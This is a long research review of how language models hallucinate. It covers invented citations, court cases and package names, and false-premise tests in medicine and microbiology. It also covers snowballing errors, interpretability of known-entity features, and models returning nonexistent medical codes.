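Skipping the hand check can produce the opposite error. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of 5,514 references in AI survey papers were "phantoms". But by the paper's own breakdown, 78.5% of these were real papers whose details the software had failed to read correctly from the PDF. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, looked like pure inventions. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

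Publicly available checking tools have the same weakness. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references, of which 71 were real. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real ones. If one reference in 300 were invented, even the lowest of these false-alarm rates, 28%, would produce more than 80 false alarms for each invented reference.

### Why published rates are so much lower than experimental ones

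Even SSRN's 1.91% is far below the rates in most prompting experiments, where models often invented between 10% and 95% of their references. Much of the difference arises because the experiments count only references written by a model, while the audits count every reference in a published paper, most of which the authors found in some other way.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers and found that 72.6% of those who answered the question mainly used Google Scholar's "cite" button to prepare references, while 17.9% exported them from publishers. Most used AI tools, but largely to polish their prose. Some researchers who ask an AI for references use one that searches for papers. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent a source, because they retrieve real papers and verify each one with ordinary code.

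Authors also catch some invented references. Suppose models supply 5% of the references in a field, 20% of these are invented, and authors remove two-thirds of the invented ones. About 0.3% of published references would then be invented, which is close to the rates for arXiv and PubMed Central. These three inputs are illustrative and nobody has measured them, so the audits can't show how much of the gap is due to checking and how much to authors seldom taking references from a model.

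Authors and reviewers could check references more. In the same survey, 41.5% of authors said they had pasted in reference entries without checking them, and 13 of 75 AI users said they had cited papers an AI suggested without reading them. Of the 30 respondents who had reviewed papers, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly. The survey is small and relies on self-reports, which probably make respondents look more careful than they are.

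Invented references have become more common in published papers, even though newer models are generally less likely to produce them. Zhao and colleagues and Topaz's group both date the steepest rise from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI research assistants that search the web and write citations automatically. This is a guess, and it seems at odds with the evidence that search reduces invention. It could still be right if these tools led authors to take many more references from models and check fewer of them.

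### Court filings

Courts and opposing lawyers can look up the earlier decisions that a lawyer cites. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023, a lawyer relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about parties who relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. By late December 2025 it held about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill.

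This threefold increase is in recorded cases, and it can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many filings contain citations from a chatbot. A case enters the database only if somebody notices the problem and a court writes about it, so the increase may reflect judges and opposing lawyers looking harder than they did in 2023. Charlotin also offers an automated reference checker, though the entries come from court decisions that others can read.

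UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real cases still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. That measure includes false statements about real cases, so it is not the rate at which the tools invent cases.

### Invented package names

Documented incidents with software packages are much rarer. The best-known was a deliberate test involving `huggingface-cli`, a package that chatbots had been recommending to programmers although it did not exist on the Python Package Index. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security, which sells security products, registered the name with an empty package and reported in March 2024 that people had downloaded it thousands of times within three months. The installation instructions for an Alibaba research project also included it.

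The test shows that people will install a package under a name that models invent, but not how many of them got the name from a model. `huggingface-cli` was also the name of a real command that came with a differently named package, so a programmer could easily have guessed it. Churilov's check of the registries found malware under at least one invented name, but there is no record of anyone installing that package on a model's advice.

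## Descriptions of things that do not exist, and what happens inside the model

Researchers have run tests like the one with `dotenv-vault-lite` in fields from bacteriology to orthodontics. They put an invented name or detail in a prompt and record whether the model's response disputes it or elaborates on it. Scoring is fairly simple because any confident description of the invented item is wrong.

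Researchers who test models with invented names have to make sure the names aren't already in use. Bang and colleagues created fictional medicines by swapping words between real names, then checked the results against a list of 250,000 drugs. For businesses, events and brands, they had language models brainstorm names and ran web searches to confirm that nothing with those names existed. Another model judged whether each response treated the invented thing as real, and it agreed with human judges about 95% of the time.

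### Invented bacteria

A bacterium's scientific name has two parts, a genus and a species, as in *Escherichia coli*. New names follow the same Latin pattern, so an invented one can easily look authentic. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, made up 200 names at the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany, using four recipes for 50 names each:

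| Recipe | Example |
|---|---|
| Two English words | Amber Field |
| Two Latin-looking words | *Solispira lumina* |
| Real genus, invented species | *Mycobacterium ferrum* |
| Invented genus, real species | *Temporibacter coli* |

The researchers asked each model only to rate its knowledge of each of these bacterial species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if it didn't recognize the name. They counted any answer except NA as a hallucination, so the test measures whether a model claims to know about a bacterium, not whether it invents traits for it.

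Across 57 models released between 2023 and 2025, 33.6% of the answers claimed some knowledge. The rate was 0.5% for GPT-5 nano and 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names and Grok 4 rejected 96%.

Many of these hallucinations were mild. According to the project's web page, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, the best models rated their knowledge as moderate or extensive for at most 0.5% of the names, and the weakest did so for about 65%. The main prompt defined "limited" as covering species with hardly any published data. A model might give *Mycobacterium ferrum* that rating because it has information about the real genus. That is a smaller error than describing how the species grows.

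The recipes range from playful names to convincing ones, but a model could reject some of the Latin names for their meaning alone. The project page's examples include *Escherichia phantasmus* and *Pseudobacterium imaginarius*. Wording also affected the ratings of real species. Münch and colleagues traced many disagreements between models to recently changed names, spelling variants and misleading prefixes such as "pseudo-".

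A low hallucination rate can also come from general caution. When the researchers tested 22 models on 3,884 real species, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4 answered NA about twice as often as the others. The models' self-ratings were still somewhat informative. When choosing traits such as cell shape from fixed options, the models averaged 72.6% accuracy on species for which they had rated their knowledge "limited" and 79.7% where they had rated it "extensive".

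Giving Llama 3 8B, a small model, the option to answer NA made almost no difference by itself. The model claimed knowledge of 98% of the invented names when the prompt didn't mention NA, and 97.5% when a short prompt did. The rate fell to 74% only when the prompt also defined each rating in detail. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed at or below 1.5% with all three prompts.

### One false detail in a patient's case

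The bacteria test asks only about the invented name, which draws attention to it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) instead hid one false detail in each of 300 simulated patient cases. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives examples, including a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". One response described the invented "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

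The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the false detail. Rates for the six models ranged from 50% to 82%. (This range must leave out the runs with a warning in the prompt, since GPT-4o's rate was only 23% in those.) Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran a similar test on GPT-5:

| Model | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
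| Average of the six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 8% |

Random sampling doesn't explain these results. Omar, Sorin and colleagues also ran the models at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, and found no significant improvement.

Missing information doesn't explain GPT-5's result well either. The model accepted about two-thirds of the false details by default, but only one in 13 after one added instruction that gave it no new medical facts. In the Helmholtz test, it also rejected nearly all the invented names when asked directly about its knowledge. Both tests suggest that GPT-5 can often detect an unfamiliar term but doesn't always act on this when it has another task, though their subjects and scoring differ too much to compare their rates.

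A warning might also make a model doubt real but rare conditions. These rates cover only false details, so they don't show whether that happened. This is why the solvable controls in Dasu and colleagues' coding benchmark were useful.

*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) tested five models on 100 orthodontics questions in May and June 2026. Of these, 45 contained something invented. In 20 it was the subject of the question, and in the other 25 it was a detail in an otherwise realistic question, such as a nonexistent bracket system listed among real ones. Claude Opus 4.5 expressed doubt in 42.2% of its responses to the 45 questions, the most of any model, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 8.9%. Software detected doubt by searching for 36 phrases, so it could have missed corrections worded differently.

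Allaf and Ozcan also counted responses that they thought could change a patient's treatment. These made up 26.7% of responses to questions with an invented element and 1.8% of the rest. Much of this gap comes from the scoring rules, because "fabricated protocol", the main category of serious error, could apply only to questions with an invented element. It is fairer to compare the two kinds of false premise. The rate was 29.0% when the invention was the subject of the question and 24.8% when it was a passing detail, so making the invention more prominent didn't protect against serious errors.

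Eyal Klang, who worked on both studies of patient cases, offers an explanation in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an article about a later study of health misinformation. Klang thinks a claim's wording influences these models more than whether it is correct. This would fit the coding benchmark, where models accepted impossible requests more often when the wording made them sound like routine work.

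### Images that were never provided

The question "What does this X-ray show?" contains no false name, but it rests on a false premise if no X-ray is attached. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions of a kind common in benchmark tests raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

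The researchers call this a "mirage" and distinguish it from hallucination because the model invents the whole input, not just a detail in it. Under the umbrella definition, it is still a hallucination, and also a fabrication.

Some descriptions even included the characters on a car's licence plate. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It often reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, but overall it more often diagnosed a disease, and the diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, the software could therefore return an alarming diagnosis instead of an error message.

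A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when researchers removed the images. Many questions must therefore be answerable from their wording or from patterns in the benchmarks. The researchers demonstrated this by training a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It then outscored both the leading models and radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark.

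GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model answers more conservatively when it is openly guessing. That is plausible, but the prompt both corrected the false premise and asked for a guess, and either change could have lowered the score.

It is harder to tell when a model ignores an image that it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the same model gives without the image, then tests whether the model's internal activity also distinguishes answers that change from those that stay the same. The comparison is only a proxy, as the paper acknowledges. A model that uses the image might still give the same answer both times if the image shows what the question suggests.

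### How one invention supports the next

These descriptions become so detailed partly because a model generates each word from its own response so far as well as from the prompt. Once a response begins "Helkand Disease is", the most likely continuations describe a disease, because similar sentences in the training text usually do. The words "a rare genetic disorder" then make a list of symptoms likely. The model is unlikely to correct itself afterward, because few texts define a disease and then say that it does not exist.

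*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes this to learned associations between sequences of words. A false premise strengthens the association with a false answer. In one example, a mention of *The Lion King* makes the model more likely to wrongly name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested this effect by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. The models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" before showing any working, and then justified the answer. GPT-3.5 was right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

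GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as support, but the product is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it wasn't. GPT-3.5 recognized 67% of its own false claims in a new conversation, and GPT-4 recognized 87%. The researchers call these claims "snowballed" hallucinations, because an earlier mistake led the models to make further claims consistent with it.

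The recognition rates may be somewhat inflated. All the numbers in the first set were prime, so the right answer to a follow-up question about a proposed factor was "no". A model that tended to answer "no" would have done well without checking the factor.

The flight questions are the most relevant to structured classification, because the prompt listed every available flight. In one case GPT-4 cited a flight from city K to city G that wasn't on the list. When shown the same list again and asked only about that flight, it correctly answered that there was none. The model had the necessary information both times but failed to use it when justifying its answer.

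Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, so that the reasoning came before the answer, eliminated errors on the senator questions and reduced them to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. But in about 95% of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a false claim that it could recognize as false when asked separately. Raising the temperature to make the output more varied didn't help.

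These error rates are now mostly of historical interest, since many newer models reason at length before answering. However, a classification prompt that asks only for a label can recreate the original conditions if the model doesn't reason first.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) looked for snowballing in longer factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It compares how often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim with how often it follows a supported one:

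$$\text{RR} = \frac{P(U_{j+1} \mid U_j)}{P(U_{j+1} \mid S_j)}$$

Here $U_j$ means that claim $j$ is unsupported, and $S_j$ means that it is supported. A ratio of 1 would mean that one unsupported claim doesn't make the next more likely. The ratio was 1.28 for the smallest model and 2.85 for the largest. This is partly because a model makes many errors in a row on a topic it has little information about. When the analysis included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.71.

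This is weaker evidence of causation than the 2023 experiment. Neighbouring claims often concern the same part of a topic, so the model may lack information about both. The paper's conclusion that errors snowball faster in larger models is also uncertain, because it rests on a ratio that can rise when a model improves. Suppose unsupported claims follow 50% of unsupported claims and 40% of supported ones, a ratio of 1.25. If the second figure falls to 20% in a larger model and the first stays the same, the ratio doubles to 2.5, even though the larger model makes fewer errors.

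Errors can also pass between models when one works from another's output. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), five models checked the first stage of such a process for 346 hallucinated figures. Llama 3 70B caught 51% of them, GPT-4o 72% and the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, 87%. The paper attributes the remaining errors to a structural limit, since reasoning alone cannot expose a wrong but plausible number without access to the source. This explains some of the missed figures, but the 36-point gap between models shows that the choice of checker matters too. The paper also projects from measured rates of decline that even the best model would catch only 60% to 65% by the fourth stage, but it did not test this directly.

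### Features that mark familiar names

The experiments so far infer from a model's answers that it can detect an unfamiliar name. Researchers can also look for this inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder, which is a second and simpler network, rewrites each list as a combination of a few recurring patterns:

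$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $b$ is a constant, each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Most $f_i$ are zero for any token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by collecting the text that activates it.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this method on models including Google's Gemma 2. They found some features that were active when the model recognized a name, such as that of an athlete or a film, and others that were active when it didn't. These features responded to whether the model could recall facts about the named person or thing.

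To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers changed them while the model was running. This amounts to replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the chat model more likely to refuse a question. When the question was about a made-up athlete, strengthening a "known" feature made the model more likely to invent an answer.

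They also found part of the mechanism, which involves attention heads, the components of a language model that move information from one token to another. Some of these heads normally carry facts about a named person from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. The "unknown" features disrupted this transfer.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features they identified also controlled refusals in the chat version. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that later training reused a mechanism from pretraining. If detecting an unfamiliar name and declining to answer are separate steps, as this suggests, that would help explain how a model can detect an invented name and still describe it.

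### A refusal that is on by default

Anthropic researchers gave a similar account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced how features influenced one another between the question and the answer. Features that represent being unable to answer were active by default when a user asked a question. A familiar name activated "known" features, which suppressed those default features and let the model answer.

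When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-name features suppressed the refusal and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the default refusal stayed on and the model declined to answer. They then artificially strengthened the "known answer" features for the same question, and the model answered that Batkin played chess.

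The same mechanism can fail without any interference. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. The researchers attribute this to his name being familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall one of his papers. Recognizing a name is a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact the user wants.

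If this account is right, partly familiar names should be especially risky. The name `dotenv-vault-lite` contains the name of a popular package, and *Mycobacterium ferrum* begins with a real genus. The familiar part might suppress the model's default refusal, which a wholly unfamiliar name would leave in place. Neither study tested software packages or bacteria, so this is only a prediction from the mechanism. Training that rewards guessing might also weaken the default refusal, but these experiments didn't vary the training.

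The interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation between internal activity and answers, because changing a feature changed what the model did. They are less informative about how often this mechanism causes hallucinations in ordinary use, since strengthening a feature can push a model into a state it would rarely reach by itself. Anthropic's researchers also reported that their tracing method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

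The evidence also comes from only a few models, all since replaced, and mostly from short questions about named people and things. It may not apply to a patient's case, where many familiar terms surround the false one, or to a long answer, which depends on more than whether the model recognized a name at the start.

Label lists are even harder to explain this way. "Economy" is a familiar word, so a mechanism that detects unfamiliar names would not stop a model from returning it as a news topic. To reject it, the model would have to compare the word with the five topics in its prompt, much as GPT-4 had to compare the flight from K to G with the list of available flights.

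## Tests of classification against a fixed label list

A medical coding system, unlike a list of five news topics, is usually too long to put in a prompt, so a model without a lookup tool has to produce the code from memory. US hospitals bill for diagnoses using ICD-10-CM, the American version of the World Health Organization's disease classification. Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* that it has about 72,000 billable codes, and a coder may need to assign as many as 12 of them to one clinical note.

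### Existence and fit

Medical codes are useful for studying fabrication because an official release lists every valid code, whereas a database of papers can omit real papers. A code missing from the release is therefore not valid in that release, and checking this takes no medical judgement.

Judging whether a code fits the patient is much harder than checking whether it exists. Researchers who study workplace health have the same difficulty when they assign codes to job descriptions. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which agreement between expert coders ranged from only 44% to 71%. Their own system matched the reference code for 42.6% of about 36,000 job descriptions, but they put human coders' agreement at only 51% to 56%. An error rate based on fit therefore partly measures disagreement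 between people, unlike a count of nonexistent codes.

That count depends on using the right release of the code list. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) describes M54.50 as a hallucination because the answer key had M54.5, the code for low back pain. But in October 2021 the US authorities split M54.5 into three more specific codes, including M54.50, so the model's answer is a real code and hospitals can no longer bill with M54.5.

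### An early test with billing codes

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, gave models the official description of a code and asked for the code. For example, the correct code for "Porphyrins, urine; quantitation and fractionation" is 84120. The test covered more than 27,000 codes that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had used within a year, drawn from ICD-10-CM, its predecessor ICD-9-CM, and CPT, a system for medical procedures. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B in December 2023.

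They reported nonexistent codes as a share of each model's wrong answers. Multiplying by the error rate gives the share of all answers, which is easier to compare with other studies. For GPT-4, the best of the four, the results were roughly these:

| Coding system | Correct | Valid but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| ICD-10-CM | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| CPT | 50% | 47% | 3% |

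Llama 2 was hardly ever right, and 30% to 45% of its answers were nonexistent codes.

The middle column uses a lenient standard for valid codes. Soroush and colleagues counted a code as valid if it appeared in a large US collection of medical vocabularies, even if it was too general for billing. If only billable ICD-10-CM codes counted, GPT-4's out-of-list share would rise from 12% to about 21%.

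The first three characters of an ICD-10-CM code give a broad category and the rest add detail. When GPT-4 got a code wrong, it most often got the first three characters right and then made a mistake. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in later models writing codes for outpatient notes. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 43.0 out of 100 when only exact matches counted and 53.8 when codes from the same branch of the classification also counted. A typical near miss was I11.0 (hypertensive heart disease with heart failure) in place of I11.9 (the same disease without heart failure).

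GPT-4 did much better on codes that the hospitals used often. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted by use, it got 75.5% exactly right, and only seven of its answers were nonexistent codes. Soroush and colleagues think this is probably because common codes appear more often in training text.

### Coding phrases in hospital notes

These models are now old, and looking up a code from its official description is simpler than reading a patient's record. In November 2026, Logan Born and colleagues reported a harder test of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. The test used SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of concepts for clinical records. A coder labels each relevant phrase in a note with a concept's number, such as 38341003 for "hypertension".

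The dataset contains 272 discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves, and about 79,000 labelled phrases. The researchers set aside 204 summaries to train a conventional system. The language models needed no such training and worked on the other 68, which contain about 24,000 labelled phrases. All codes had to come from the US release of 1 March 2025.

Each model did the task in four settings:

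- **Phrases supplied:** The prompt gave the note and the phrases to code, in batches of 50. The model had to return exactly one code for each.
- **Exact positions:** The model found the phrases itself, and gave a code and the position of each phrase's first and last characters.
- **Occurrence counts:** The model found the phrases and gave a code, but identified each one by its wording and by whether it was the first, second or a later occurrence.
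- **Retrieval:** The model found the phrases, a search program returned the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose among them.

The table shows how many codes did not exist in the required release. The first figure in each cell is the share of all codes returned, and the second is the share of distinct codes:

| Setting | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
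|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases supplied | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
| Exact positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Occurrence counts | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The two figures differ because real codes recur more often than nonexistent ones. Suppose a model returns 100 codes, of which 85 are real and 15 are nonexistent. The 85 include only 20 different codes, because conditions such as hypertension come up repeatedly, and the 15 include 12 different codes. Nonexistent codes are then 15% of all codes returned but 12 of the 32 distinct codes, or 38%. This is close to GPT-5.2's result with the phrases supplied. In the same setting, Claude Opus 4.6 repeated a real code a little over three times as often, on average, as a nonexistent one.

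Born and colleagues write in their introduction that 20–55% of generated codes were invalid, but that range counts each distinct code only once. A hospital that used these models without retrieval would find a nonexistent code in roughly one in nine to one in five entries. The distinct-code figure also tends to rise as a model codes more text, because real codes start repeating sooner than invented ones, so it is a poor way to compare settings in which the models returned different numbers of codes.

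### When the phrases are supplied

Some inventions might occur because a model picks out a phrase that has no SNOMED CT code and then has to write something. Supplying the phrases removes this problem, since somebody has already found a code for each. It also allows a full account of the results:

| Model | Correct | Valid but wrong | Nonexistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
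| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |

For every 1,000 phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 returned about 453 correct codes, 411 real codes that did not match the answer key, and 136 codes that did not exist. Deleting the nonexistent codes would leave 864, of which only 52% would be correct. All three models returned more codes that were real but wrong than codes that did not exist.

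Whether a valid code counts as correct depends on the answer key, and the researchers had a conflict of interest in making it. Most of them work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system. They used that system to relabel the data because the original labels were inconsistent and covered only part of SNOMED CT. They acknowledge the bias and include their own system's score only as an upper bound. They also had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, review the new labels, and it removed 13% of them, including some that were right.

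Near misses also count as errors, so "Adverse reaction" is wrong if the key has "Adverse reaction to drug". A different key could therefore move many codes between the first two columns. It would hardly affect the third, because anyone can check whether a code is in the March 2025 release.

According to the paper's abstract, supplying the phrases made hallucination worse. All three models did worse on both measures than in the occurrence-count setting, although GPT-5.2's hallucinated share of all codes rose by less than one percentage point. Results were less consistent when compared with the exact-position setting. GPT-5.2 did worse on both measures with the phrases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did half a percentage point worse on all codes but slightly better on distinct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had practically the same rate for all codes and a lower rate for distinct ones.

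The results indicate that models still invent codes when they are given the exact phrases to code. Even where invention increased, the results don't show that supplying the phrases caused the increase. When the models chose their own phrases, they missed many and may have skipped the ones that were hardest to code. When the phrases were supplied, the models had to attempt every one.

As a further check, Born and colleagues took the 100 phrases that most often received nonexistent codes, for each model and setting, and looked for the same wording in the answer key. In settings where the models chose the phrases, 50% to 81% of the 100 had a valid code somewhere in the key, so the models invented many codes when a right answer was available.

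*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested models on choosing a photograph's class from a list in the prompt. Every model gave answers outside the list most often when the photograph showed none of the listed classes.

The exact-position prompt for SNOMED CT let the models abstain by writing a row of zeros if they were uncertain or could not find a code. The phrases-supplied and occurrence-count prompts had no such option. Even with this option, 12% to 19% of the codes in the exact-position setting were nonexistent. The paper doesn't specify whether the zeros counted as nonexistent codes, but they probably didn't, since the retrieval prompt also allowed them and its rates of nonexistent codes were almost zero.

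### Kinds of bad code

#### Codes that fail the check digit

The last digit of every SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the digits before it to catch copying errors. Changing any one digit of 38341003 gives a number that fails the check, so software can reject it without looking it up in the list. A made-up number with a random last digit would pass about one time in ten.

Check digits help distinguish invented codes from outdated ones. A retired code still has a correct check digit because it was once official. A code that fails the check cannot have been valid in any release, so the model must have made it up or garbled a real one.

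In the paper's tables, malformed codes made up 96% to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes in the settings without retrieval, and nearly all of them failed the check digit. But the paper's conclusion says that only about a third of the erroneous codes were malformed. The tables are more likely to be right, because the detailed discussion of check digits agrees with them. The conclusion's figure may be based on the wrong total, since malformed codes averaged 36% of all distinct codes, including the real ones.

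If the models had picked the last digit at random, the formula would be expected to reject 90% of the nonexistent codes. The actual share may be higher because the formula always catches a real code with one digit changed. Some invented numbers that pass may also happen to be real codes, which the study counts as valid. A hospital could catch almost all of the nonexistent codes with this simple arithmetic.

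#### Retired codes

Without retrieval, 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct codes were real but retired. These are in addition to the nonexistent codes, because the release still lists retired codes and marks them as inactive. Amazon's medical coding service, which the researchers also tested, returned no nonexistent codes, but 3.5% of its codes were retired. If a task allows only active codes, the share of distinct codes outside the list rises from 34.5% to about 39% for Claude Opus 4.6 with the phrases supplied.

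Born and colleagues suggest that training text often includes codes without identifying their release. A model could then accurately reproduce a retired code.

#### Codes from extensions

National health services and companies can add their own concepts to SNOMED CT in extensions. The code for each added concept contains a number identifying the organization that created it. When given the phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 used codes from two extensions, those of Britain's National Health Service and Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used codes from ten extensions in the exact-position setting. The models also produced about a dozen organization numbers that don't exist.

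A code from a real extension may be correct. Amazon's service returned codes from 14 extensions, all of which must have been in the US release, since none of the service's codes counted as nonexistent. But using extension codes can make records inconsistent, because two hospitals may record the same condition under different organizations' codes.

#### Codes from another system

GPT-5.2 sometimes returned codes from LOINC, a separate system for laboratory tests and other measurements. For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, it gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that measurement. In another case it gave 33728-7 for the same abbreviation, which is the LOINC code for the maximum size of a tumour. The study's count of nonexistent codes includes both, although both exist in LOINC.

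### Common phrases and obscure numbers

The study found a negligible correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept is and how often models gave it a nonexistent code. The frequency of the phrase itself made no detectable difference, so a misspelling that appears once was about as likely to receive a nonexistent code as a common term. More specific concepts were slightly more likely to receive one, with a correlation of 0.09 across all models and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but even the larger correlation accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

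The phrases that most often led to nonexistent codes were mainly routine blood-test abbreviations such as MCV, MCH and RDW. These are common in hospital notes, and a model can easily explain what they mean.

This seems to conflict with the results for billing codes, where models did better on frequently used codes. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) also found that familiarity strongly predicted whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B gave the right identifier for a biological term. But these studies measured correct answers, while the SNOMED CT correlation concerns nonexistent codes. They may also have used better measures of what the models had read. One measure in *Predicting Failures* was how often the identifiers appear in biomedical articles, whereas Born and colleagues counted how often concepts come up in discharge summaries. Doctors who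 write "MCV" don't normally add its SNOMED CT number, so a phrase can be very common while its code is rare in training text.

The form of the code also matters. *From Memorization to Generalization* (2025) distinguishes arbitrary identifiers, such as GO:0005634 for a cell's nucleus, from those that resemble the name, such as TP53 for "tumor protein p53". A model might work out TP53 from the name, but it can only know GO:0005634 by having memorized it. SNOMED CT codes are arbitrary, so a model can interpret a phrase correctly and still be unable to derive its code.

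### What retrieval changed

With retrieval, GPT-5.2 returned no nonexistent SNOMED CT codes, and the two Claude models returned one each. Retrieval supplied five candidates with their code numbers, so the model only had to copy one. The results therefore fit the idea that missing information causes most invented codes. In one of the two exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a nonexistent code for "foot drop" even though it could choose from the list or answer "none".

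Accuracy appeared to fall sharply. The paper uses F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 fell from 61% in the occurrence-count setting to 23% with retrieval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 55% to 19% for GPT-5.2, and from 44% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A weak search could explain some of the drop. A model can't choose the right code if it isn't among the five candidates, and the search may miss that code because an abbreviation such as "MCH" looks nothing like a full medical name. The researchers always used five candidates and did not try to find the best search settings.

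However, the two F1 scores may not measure the same thing. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45% of the phrases when they were supplied, but its recall in the occurrence-count setting was 55%. That would mean it coded more phrases correctly when it also had to find them, which is odd. GPT-5.2 shows a larger gap, with 30% and 45%. These figures would make sense if recall in the occurrence-count setting counted every phrase a model found, even when it assigned the wrong code.

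The study's other accuracy measure, by contrast, rose with retrieval for all three models, including from 9% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.6. This measure is the overlap between the characters in the text that the model assigns to a concept and those that the answer key assigns to it, averaged across concepts. The evidence that retrieval prevents nonexistent codes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it reduces accuracy.

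Specialized systems avoided the apparent trade-off. KIRI, an open-source program that looks phrases up in a dictionary, returned no nonexistent codes and had an F1 of 78%. It can't return a code that its dictionary doesn't contain, much as constrained decoding would prevent a language model from returning a label outside the list. KIRI also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the other 204 summaries.

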